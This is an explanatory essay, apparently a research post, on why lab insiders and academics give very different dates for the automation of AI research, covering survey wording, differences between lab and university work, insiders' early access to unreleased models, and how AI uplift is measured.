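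An average can also hide automation. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks in every project at a company, people are involved in every project. If it leads every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the others, the average is the same, but in some areas AI already takes the work from request to result, with people only supervising. Because Anthropic's total can't distinguish these cases, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

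Even a complete set of ratings wouldn't show exactly when full automation had arrived. Epoch AI points out that some tasks exist only because people do the research. AI systems may never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can share results another way, so that task could stay at AL0 forever without delaying full automation. New tasks that aren't on any list could also appear.

### What wording does to a date

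The forecasts above have different dates because they describe different events, but dates can also differ widely when the events are nearly the same. In the 2023 Expert Survey, the forecast was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 edition, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

The researchers assigned authors to the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than the surgeon can, it is hard to see what part of surgery would remain for another 69 years. Patients' preference for human surgeons can't explain the difference either, since both versions asked only what would be feasible.

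One possible reason is that the occupations version first asked people about particular jobs. Somebody who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed may find automation less plausible than somebody who has read the phrase "every task". The survey asked about the occupation "AI researcher" in this version, so the same effect may partly explain the late date for that question.

An invented example separates the two problems. Elena, a researcher, has firm and consistent views about the future. She thinks that by 2029 AI agents will take a research question and return a finished study for a manager to check. By 2031 they will do all the coding at the leading labs. By 2036 they will choose research directions as well as the best scientists do, but until 2039 they will cost more than the people they could replace. She expects governments to require human approval for large training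 runs until 2043. Robotics will take longer, and only in 2060 will the last physical task become cheaper to automate than to have people do. Her answer to "When will AI be automated?" could be any of these dates, depending only on what the interviewer means.

| What the interviewer means | Elena's answer |
|---|---|
| AI contributes meaningfully to frontier development | It already does |
| An AI does AI research under human supervision | 2029 |
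| AI can replace a lab's entire coding staff | 2031 |
| AI can do all AI R&D, at any price | 2036 |
| AI can do all AI R&D more cheaply than people | 2039 |
| A company leaves all AI R&D to AI, approvals included | 2043 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2060 |

A journalist could report that Elena expects automated AI research in 2029 or in 2043, and either report would be accurate. Her answers span 31 years even though she never changes her mind. But she gives the same year for automating every task as for automating every occupation, as a consistent person should. Better definitions would explain the differences among her other answers, but not the 69 years that the surveyed authors put between the last two rows. That gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either of the survey's dates.

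### What remains when the question is the same

Different definitions could account for the entire 19-year gap between OpenAI's goal and the surveyed academics' date. Elena puts the corresponding events 31 years apart. The two dates alone don't show that OpenAI and the academics disagree about anything.

Dario Amodei's statement is harder to reconcile with the surveys. He expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that is close to what the surveyed authors were dating. His "almost" could exclude physical work, and he said nothing about price, but the LEAP panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people either. The panel's median expert still gave 2050, assuming that AGI comes this century. The panel's AGI does have to beat nine in ten professionals, but that is hardly a higher bar than "almost all humans". Most of the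 twenty-odd years between the two forecasts must therefore come from different expectations about AI.

People also disagree when they answer the same question, as the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study did about the chance of slow progress. LEAP's professional groups, though, rarely differed from one another on identical questions. The panel has too few lab insiders to show that they would agree with academics if both used the same definitions, but its results suggest that some of the apparent disagreement between professions comes from asking them different questions.

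The remaining disagreement is largely about how far current automation is from the last steps. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents for more of every kind of research activity than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. One forecaster may conclude that AI can't do planning, while another may recall that Claude led almost none of Anthropic's work in February and expect AI's role in planning to grow in the same way. Their forecasts can differ by decades even if they agree on the definition of full automation and on every figure.

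A strict definition of "automation" still leaves "AI research" undefined. Epoch AI's list describes a frontier company, where the job includes keeping a large cluster of chips running. The 2023 survey gave respondents only the words "AI researcher". Most of them work at universities, and many were probably thinking of their own jobs.

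## How research at a lab differs from research at a university

Lab insiders and academics both call their work "AI research", but their jobs are fairly different. If each group is forecasting when its own job will be automated, that could explain part of the difference between their forecasts, and both could be right.

### One shared model or many separate papers

At a frontier lab, much of the research feeds into the same few models. OpenAI describes this research as a labour-intensive process aimed at getting each new improvement into one of its core models. The earlier test of training on easy problems first would be one step in that process, and a failure at any step can hold up everything else. Even small, unoriginal improvements can be worth making. For example, a well-known trick that cuts the cost of a hypothetical $500 million training run by 2% saves $10 million.

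Lab researchers also share far more code than any one of them has read. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Karel D'Oosterlinck, on how the company's coding agent, Codex, helps him work with it. Codex reads the relevant Slack discussions, fetches colleagues' experimental code, picks out useful changes and writes notes with links to everything it found. It then sets up the experiment, choosing many settings that D'Oosterlinck could choose only with much more effort.

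University researchers mostly work towards papers. Reviewers want to know whether a paper is new and what it explains, so they might well reject one about a 2% saving from a well-known trick. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of citations was. In 2020, the median paper from an all-academic team scored 2.8 times as high as the median paper from an all-company team. But in a separate set of influential language and vision models, company teams produced 25 that set records in 2022, while academic teams produced two. Unusual citations are only a rough sign of new ideas, but these results fit the view that universities reward novelty and companies reward performance.

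Academics also have far less computing power. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At OpenAI in August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents alone, at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Professors also teach, supervise students and write grant proposals, so someone who imagines AI taking over a professor's whole job may be including those tasks.

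### Why lab work gives clearer feedback

An AI agent does best when it can quickly find out whether an attempt worked, because it can then try again, hundreds of times if necessary. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. Much of a lab's work can be checked this way, such as whether code runs or whether a change shortens a training run. But no program can check whether a paper correctly explains why a method works. Reviewers take months to give an opinion, often disagree, and may be proved wrong years later.

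The table pairs each of the six phases of lab research on Epoch AI's list with its nearest university counterpart and shows roughly how soon anyone can tell whether the work was good.

| Phase | At a frontier lab | In a university group | When the quality becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which projects to start, continue and give chips to | Choose a question worth a student's next year | After months or years |
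| Design | Turn ideas into experiments and engineering plans | Devise a method, or a test that isolates a cause | After the experiment, and sometimes only at a larger scale |
| Build | Write shared code and create datasets | Write code and create datasets for a paper | Within minutes or hours for most code |
| Run | Keep training runs, large clusters and public services working | Run jobs on a few chips | Within minutes for a crash, later for subtler faults |
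| Analyse | Interpret experiments, study models in use, follow outside research | Explain why a result occurred | Sometimes after years |
| Communicate | Share findings, progress and decisions with colleagues | Write papers and answer reviewers | Within days for colleagues, months for reviewers |

Both kinds of researcher do all six, but a lab has much more building and running to do. A group with four GPUs has hardly any of the work involved in keeping a huge cluster running. Some lab work is also vaguely defined. Epoch AI points out that an AI that can fine-tune a small model may still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

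### Where OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to classify the text that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category kept growing, but text for technical help and for monitoring training runs also grew notably. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Only high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text.

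This roughly fits the idea that agents spread first to work with quick feedback. But counting text probably understates how much agents contribute to planning. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence to write, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of what people write too. A researcher can hand over a decision in a few words by asking an agent which of three experiments to run and following its advice.

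The company also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Few professors would think of all those jobs when asked about AI researchers.

### What eight researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers about how they saw their work, at a time when agents could do little of it. Three worked at large industrial AI labs or had recently done so, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one worked at a start-up.

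They said that planning mattered a great deal but took little time, while coding and debugging took much of their time. They thought writing a first version of the code, debugging it and watching training runs would be easier to automate than choosing research directions and interpreting results. Their views were mixed or unclear on detailed planning, making code efficient and organising training across many machines.

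Their outlooks for the next five years varied widely:

- Two expected agents to write the code and run whole experiments from a plain-language description.
- Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks.
- Two expected only modest help. One of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% "pretty optimistic".

All eight expected automation to come mainly through engineering. The two optimists' predictions have been the most accurate so far, since Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

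Owen also asked participants how much such an AI would help them. One, who had spent at least a month testing variants of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, said it would automate work that took up 60% of their time. Another studied puzzling behaviour in big models by reducing it to the simplest possible example. This person thought the AI would save hours or days in a project lasting months, because writing the code themselves was part of understanding the problem.

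These two people were estimating the value of the same hypothetical AI, so their estimates differed because of their work. The two participants who expected least from the next five years also doubted that such an AI would speed up research much. Owen notes that they could have had the same expectations of AI's abilities as everyone else but considered those abilities less useful.

### Small improvements and rare ideas

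The main argument for early dates is that most progress at the frontier comes from routine work. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, makes a similar argument in his newsletter. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

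Hoskins made much the same case in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* (2023), arguing that the best models were improving through more chips, better data and careful tuning, and made little use of the novel methods on which academics had built their careers. Hoskins concluded that academics give late dates because they don't want to admit that they could soon be irrelevant. But lab researchers could lose their jobs too. According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the job they worry most about automating is their own, yet they still expect it to be automated soon.

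The usual reply is that routine work depends on rare ideas for its direction. Years of tuning the networks that came before the transformer might never have led to today's models. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that current language models could have such ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field. If so, an AI system has no quick score to learn from. Clark accepts part of this. He told a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, that he is very confident about further gains in engineering but that the evidence on paradigm-shifting insights is thin. According to the news site The Decoder, he noted in the spring of 2026 that no AI system had yet produced anything like the transformer.

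Both sides could be right, because a company may be able to build its next two models entirely from small improvements. An AI that made only such improvements would have to choose well among hundreds of candidates, but it wouldn't need to invent something as new as the transformer. The rare ideas become decisive if the small improvements run out before AI systems can come up with new ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* leaves open whether automated research would only speed up progress within today's approach or change the nature of AI.

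Anthropic also argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. That is a good reason to expect faster research, but not to expect full automation soon, since people would still choose what to pursue.

Rare ideas matter in research at companies as well as at universities. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and Liang and colleagues list it among several recent breakthroughs that came mostly from industry. People at labs have seen what a single new idea can do, so lack of experience with such ideas can't alone explain why they expect automated AI research sooner.

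### A faster kernel and a new training method

A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a chip. To speed one up, an agent writes a new version, checks that it gives the same answers as the old one, times it and tries again. Each attempt takes few resources, and the goal is to improve a single number, the running time. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark that Chinese researchers built so that AI systems could practise this on Huawei's chips.

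Kernels are difficult for people to write, and one of Owen's two pessimists said in 2024 that AI was "pretty far away" from the reasoning needed to design them. Anthropic has since published results on a similar task, in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model as much as it can without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. But they suggest that AI can improve very quickly at a hard task that has a clear score.

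Tests on small models can mislead researchers who are inventing a training method. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. In interviews with five current and former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher said that this method may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. An AI agent that tried it on a small model could have received a clear score and wrongly concluded that the method doesn't work. To discover that it does, somebody would have had to use much more computing power on an idea that seemed to have failed.

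Anthropic gave groups of Claude agents a problem of this kind, which was to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

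The agents therefore raised the score far more than people did, but had trouble moving to larger models, as the example of human feedback would suggest. Agents also have room to improve at applying known training methods. The Decoder reports that the best systems reached about half the human score on PostTrainBench, which compares models fine-tuned by AI with versions made by people.

Labs routinely work on both kernels and training methods, so lab work includes both easier and harder tasks. If people base their forecasts on their own jobs, lab insiders should also disagree with one another, depending on which of these tasks they do.

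### Telling the job from the employer

If people's forecasts depend on the kind of research they picture being automated, those who do similar work should give similar dates wherever they are employed. A university researcher who optimises kernels should give a date similar to that of a kernel engineer at a lab, and a lab scientist who tries to explain how models work should give one closer to a professor's. Field and colleagues interviewed one professor who fits this pattern. The professor described AI research as largely an enormous search through the settings that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

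That professor was unusual. Most of the lab researchers in those interviews thought small improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. This fits both explanations, because the two groups did different work and had different employers. Owen's interviews are some evidence that the job alone doesn't explain the difference. All eight participants were thinking about engineering and largely agreed on which problems were hard, but they differed greatly over when AI would solve them.

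A survey could separate the two explanations by asking everyone when AI could do each task on a list like Epoch AI's, and how much of their own week each task takes up. If insiders and academics gave similar dates for each task, the mix of tasks would explain most of the gap. If insiders gave earlier dates even for speeding up a kernel, something else about their employer would have to matter. Surveyors could also randomly choose half of each group to read about a lab engineer's job and the other half to read about a professor's, then ask when AI could do that job. A large difference between the halves would show that forecasts depend heavily on which job people have in mind.

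The best evidence might come from people who move from a university to a lab and keep doing the same kind of research. If within a few months they expect automated AI research much sooner than they did before, the change must come from something they found at the lab, such as models that nobody outside the company has seen.

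## What insiders know about unreleased models

Lab insiders often work with a model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can try it. If what they see makes early automation look likely, academics may give later dates only because they are judging older models. In that case, academics should give earlier dates as each new model comes out. How much of the gap this could explain depends on how far ahead insiders are and what they learn.

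### More than an early look at a model

METR assessed Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and the material it reviewed shows how much a company knows about itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists performance data for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes forecasts of a future model's performance.

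The table below sorts such knowledge by what a forecaster can learn from it. The first three examples are Buck's, from *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

| Private knowledge | What it can tell a forecaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What AI can do, some months before the public finds out | OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release |
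| Scaling experiments | Whether models keep improving with more computing power and data | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" results, on how to balance model size against training data, before DeepMind published them |
| Research ideas in progress | Whether a known weakness may soon disappear | OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason step by step |
| Compute use and plans | How large the coming experiments and training runs can be | Anthropic showed METR how much computing power each kind of training used |
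| Internal usage data | How much of the research agents already do | OpenAI kept such figures to itself until it published some in September 2026 |

Scaling experiments and new ideas matter most for long-range forecasts. A model six months from release shows what the public will have by then, but a small experiment can show that a new method keeps improving with more computing power, which is some evidence about models that are years away.

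Buck doubts that AI companies have many secret methods. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. That suggests the main methods are widely known. But Buck adds that these developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so they may be further behind in methods than their models' performance suggests.

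Employees also know less than the word "insider" suggests. Companies restrict some information to particular teams, and staff have to wait for news about competitors much as outsiders do. Buck thinks a technical employee's knowledge is probably more than halfway from that of a well-connected outside researcher to that of the chief executive. Buck values all this private information about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

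That estimate is a guess about what helps in making AI safe, not what helps in predicting when AI research will be automated. Buck also talks to lab researchers all the time, so a professor who knows nobody at the labs would learn more by joining one than Buck would.

### Lead times from one month to ten

OpenAI had GPT-4 for at least half a year before releasing it in March 2023. Field and colleagues note that the company reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the release. Buck counts seven months from the end of the main training. The gap was longer for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. An early version, Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before o1 came out in September 2024. Those ten months are probably a better measure of OpenAI's lead in the method than of its lead with a finished product.

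Outsiders had a fair idea of what Claude Mythos Preview could do long before most of them could have tried it. According to Buck, Anthropic published test results one month after it began using the model internally, at a time when it had no plans to release it. Anthropic's charts mark the start of internal access separately from the model's release, and by March 2026 the company was already polling its research staff on how much the model helped them.

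The same is true of the internal agents that OpenAI used to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and they produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A computer verified the proof.

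OpenAI announced that success publicly, but only people at the company could give the same agents an ordinary research problem and see where they failed. Companies announce a system's best results, while insiders who use it daily also see what it can't do, so they have private reasons for doubt as well as for confidence.

A lead can also be worth more than its length suggests. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Sottiaux called the Astra model probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. He wrote that productivity rose so much that the company moved some plans up from mid-2027 to its autumn 2026 developer event.

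Part of the advantage remains even after a model comes out, because insiders can run it for longer. Parekh (2026) writes in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that a 36-hour research run at a lab uses 31 million tokens, while a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use roughly 3 million in the same time. A professor on that plan and a lab researcher could therefore form different opinions of the same model.

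Academics who study how models work inside often need open-weight models, which are even further behind the labs' internal models than the best public ones are. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. If a lab's internal model is six months ahead of the best public models, it is ten months ahead of any model whose internals these academics can study.

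### Why six months of foresight barely moves a date

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a six-month lead is 1.5 doublings, so an insider sees a model that can do tasks about 2.8 times as long as those the best public model can do.

| Lead | Doublings | Tasks the insider's model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (test results for Mythos Preview) | 0.25 | 1.2 times as long |
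| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate of what private information is worth) | 0.6 | 1.5 times as long |
| 6 months (safety work on GPT-4) | 1.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| 10 months (o1) | 2.5 | 5.7 times as long |

These estimates of the leads assume today's pace of horizon growth. Horizons grew more slowly when GPT-4 and o1 were secret, so those two leads were smaller at the time.

Access to a model that can do tasks nearly three times as long hardly changes a forecast based on the trend, though the model may feel like a different kind of tool. Suppose the best public model can do 16-hour tasks and an insider has one that can do 45-hour tasks. The insider and an academic agree that automating AI research takes a model that can do 160-hour tasks, about a month's work. Starting from the public model, the academic counts 3.3 doublings in task length and expects to wait 13 months. The insider counts 1.8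 doublings and expects to wait 7 months.

Their forecasts are six months apart, the length of the insider's lead, only because the insider is dating the first such model inside a company and the academic is dating the first one the public can use. If both gave the date of public release, they would agree. As long as both extend the same trend, a six-month lead can't move a date by more than six months, whatever length of task they choose and however fast horizons double.

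The insider's model might be above the trend. If it could do tasks twice as long as the trend predicted, the forecast date would be one more doubling time, or four months, earlier.

Evidence that the trend itself has become steeper would matter more, and METR found some at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. An estimate that includes the internal models has Anthropic improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. Somebody who thought the remaining progress would take six years at the old pace could shorten that to about three. But Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it is 1.4 when other labs' models are included, which would shorten the six years to a little over four.

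So a change of pace can move a forecast date by years, and by a decade for someone who expected to wait twenty years at the old pace. But few people who expect to wait that long base their forecast on extending a trend. Most think the trend will stop before full automation, or that it measures the wrong thing.

### How one observation can move a median by decades

Private evidence can matter far more to someone who doubts the trend. Suppose an academic named Felix sees a 20% chance that current methods, with more computing power, are enough to automate AI research. If they are, he is sure it will happen by the end of 2032. If they aren't, he thinks the field needs a new idea, which is equally likely to arrive in any of the next forty years. His median is 2047, because by the end of that year the 20% for current methods and 15/40 of the remaining 80%, which is 30%, add up to 50%.

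Suppose Felix then joins a lab and sees an unreleased model that picks promising experiments as well as his best colleagues do. Suppose also that he is four times as likely to see such a model if current methods are enough as if they aren't. Out of 100 possible worlds, current methods are enough in 20, and he would see such a model in, say, 16 of those. They aren't enough in the other 80, and he would see it in 16 of those too. Having seen it, he knows he is in one of these 32 worlds, and current methods are enough in half of them.

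His 20% has become 50%, and his median has moved from 2047 to 2032, though he hasn't changed his mind about how long a new idea would take to arrive. The median moved so far because the halfway point of his probability used to fall in the long stretch of years when the field is waiting for an idea.

| Compared with a world where current methods aren't enough, the evidence is | Felix's chance that they are enough | His median |
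|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11% | About 2050 |
| Equally likely | 20% | 2047 |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 2042 |
| Four times as likely | 50% | 2032 |

The effect also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Bruno, the forecaster introduced at the start who named 2045, gave only a 10% chance of automation by 2028. If that 10% is the probability he assigns to current methods being enough, the same evidence would raise it to 31% and bring his median forward to 2037 or 2038.

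Private evidence could therefore explain a gap of decades only if that evidence is much more likely when current methods are enough to automate AI research than when the field needs a new idea. A higher score on a coding test wouldn't explain the gap, because people who think the field needs a new idea also expect coding scores to rise. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. A computer can check a proof, so a sceptic could expect AI to succeed there and still fail at choosing what to research. But someone who thought no current system could find a deep new argument should be shocked by the proof. Either way, academics can weigh it just as well as insiders can.

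Evidence on what might slow research down would be more useful to Felix, and some of it is still secret. METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. According to METR, the company said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. If that is right, Anthropic knows useful things about research that neither its competitors nor professors know.

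Secret information can also lead insiders to predict later dates. One of Buck's examples is the discovery that training models much more on long tasks, with rewards for success, wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew this well before outsiders did. An insider who had counted on that method would have had a private reason to predict a later date than before.

### Whether outsiders come round

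Insiders lose their advantage once a model is released. By the autumn of 2023, anyone could use GPT-4 and learn what people at OpenAI had learned from it a year earlier. If access to unreleased models were the main reason insiders expect automated AI research sooner, academics should adopt the insiders' dates after a delay roughly as long as the insiders' head start.

The LEAP experts gave their median of 2050 at least 15 months after Dario Amodei had named 2026 or 2027, a delay longer than any of the leads above. By then they could use models at least as capable as any that Amodei is likely to have seen before he spoke, and they still disagreed with him by more than twenty years. Early access to models is therefore a poor explanation for most of the gap. This doesn't rule out private knowledge altogether, because unpublished research ideas could have stayed secret for longer than the models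 did.

Published authors moved their forecast 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Seeing a new model can evidently change academics' minds. But they probably weren't catching up with what insiders already knew, because ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, as Buck points out.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a better example of private information changing outsiders' minds. Mowshowitz says it led many people to expect automated research sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, a writer outside the labs, reached a timeline like an insider's by extrapolating from the ratings Anthropic had published of its own work. He concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that something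 near full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

METR's team was also surprised to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic in the autumn, according to Mowshowitz. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and private information on the pace of progress. Trying the unreleased models had apparently not been enough to make the team expect the acceleration. Either Anthropic's records of its own progress were more persuasive than trying the models, or research sped up in the meantime.

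These people follow AI closely, and many of them already expected advanced AI fairly soon. All the academic surveys described earlier took place before METR's report, so they can't show whether professors would react the same way, but a LEAP round in 2027 could. If its computer scientists move their median at least ten years earlier and cite the internal figures as their reason, private knowledge will look much more important than it does now.

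Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR's report, since people at the labs had been saying in public that their private information pointed to early dates. An academic who trusted them could have adopted their dates without seeing any unreleased models. Most didn't, perhaps because they suspected that enthusiasm or money motivated the claims. Academics' distrust of insiders may therefore explain more of the gap than insiders' private knowledge does.

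### The same evidence, read differently

Seeing unreleased models and internal data does not make the date of automated AI research obvious, since METR and Anthropic have often interpreted the same documents differently. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR read a private version with fewer redactions. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

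In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR (2026) was harsher about the previous report, from February. After seeing private evidence for that report too, METR found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

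These disagreements are narrow. Both sides think that research is speeding up, and whether the factor is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to a date. METR remarks that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to put it together. This matters more for long-range forecasts. Felix needed evidence that clearly favoured one kind of world, but people who have seen a great deal of Anthropic's private data say that it is ambiguous.

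People can disagree about what a figure means even after it is published. Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled what Anthropic's published rise in code per engineer implies for the speed of research, and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Lab insiders also disagree widely about when AI research will be automated, though they use the same unreleased models every day.

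### Whether labs will keep their best models to themselves

The advantage could grow if companies stop releasing the models that are best at research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release them at all, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company or government policy.

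Participants most often cited competition as a reason to keep a model internal, raising it in 12 interviews. If a company sells a model capable of AI research, its rivals can use it to catch up. Participants in ten interviews cited the shortage of chips, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run its own experiments. One former insider suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A company might also release a weaker, cheaper model trained on the outputs of the one it keeps.

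Labs also have financial reasons not to keep models secret. A start-up founder told the interviewers that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise enormous sums every year and show investors growing revenue. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, as often as the shortage of chips. Buck also expects competition to shorten lead times in the near term, since OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more.

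Buck expects this to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI is speeding up its research. That company would have less need to release its best model and more reason to hide it. Outsiders might also learn less from the models it did release if it sold finished applications that hid how the underlying model worked.

Safety fears have since become another reason to hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. According to Parekh's summary of the article, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or even train them at all.

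A lead of the same number of months would matter more if research accelerated. If time horizons doubled every two months, a six-month lead would be three doublings, and insiders would be using models that could do tasks eight times as long as the best public models could. If a company automated its research with a model it never released, academics could still be debating when that would happen after it already had.

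Published data can reduce what only insiders know, even when a model stays secret. OpenAI released its usage figures in September 2026 partly, it said, because the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the labs. In November it released a second set, which included its own index of model capabilities. Both releases were voluntary. California requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but those reports go to a state emergency office.

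Amodei has proposed that labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before a lab uses it to help build its successor. Academics would then have about three months with each model before it could be used to develop the next. If their forecasts for automated AI research were still twenty years later than insiders' forecasts, insiders' access to unreleased models would be unlikely to explain the gap.

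## Whether using the tools shows how close automation is

Lab insiders can watch AI take over parts of their jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, until recently refused to use even autocomplete. In an interview quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he describes a workplace where people manage groups of agents and hardly anyone edits code all the time. An Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. People whose work has changed this much in a year may well expect AI to take over the rest of it soon. But an AI that speeds people up may still be far from replacing them, and people are bad at judging how much it speeds them up.

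### Four kinds of speedup

Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI tools than without them. People use the word for at least four quantities: the amount of output, the speed of a given task, a researcher's total useful work, and the speed of AI progress. These can differ greatly.

Gita, a hypothetical lab researcher, works 40 hours a week. Before she had agents, she spent 10 of those hours writing about 500 lines of code, and the other 30 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. She still spends 10 hours on code, but now produces 4,000 lines, eight times as many. The agents use two lines where she would have used one, so she finishes a given piece of code four times as fast. Half of what she builds, such as interactive dashboards, hardly helps her research, and she would never have made it by hand.

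That leaves her with twice as much useful code as before, which would once have taken her 20 hours. Her other 30 hours of work haven't changed. She now does in 40 hours what used to take 50, so her total useful work has risen by 25%.

AI progress speeds up by even less, because experiments need chips as well as people. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates, as a rule of thumb, that if a company's staff work X times as fast, its research goes X^0.55 times as fast. It would go X times as fast if the company also had X times the computing power for experiments. If everyone at a company sped up as much as Gita, its research would go 1.25^0.55, or 1.13, times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to this kind of research. The other third comes from using more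 computing power in training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. AI progress would therefore be 2/3 × 1.13 + 1/3, or 1.09, times as fast.

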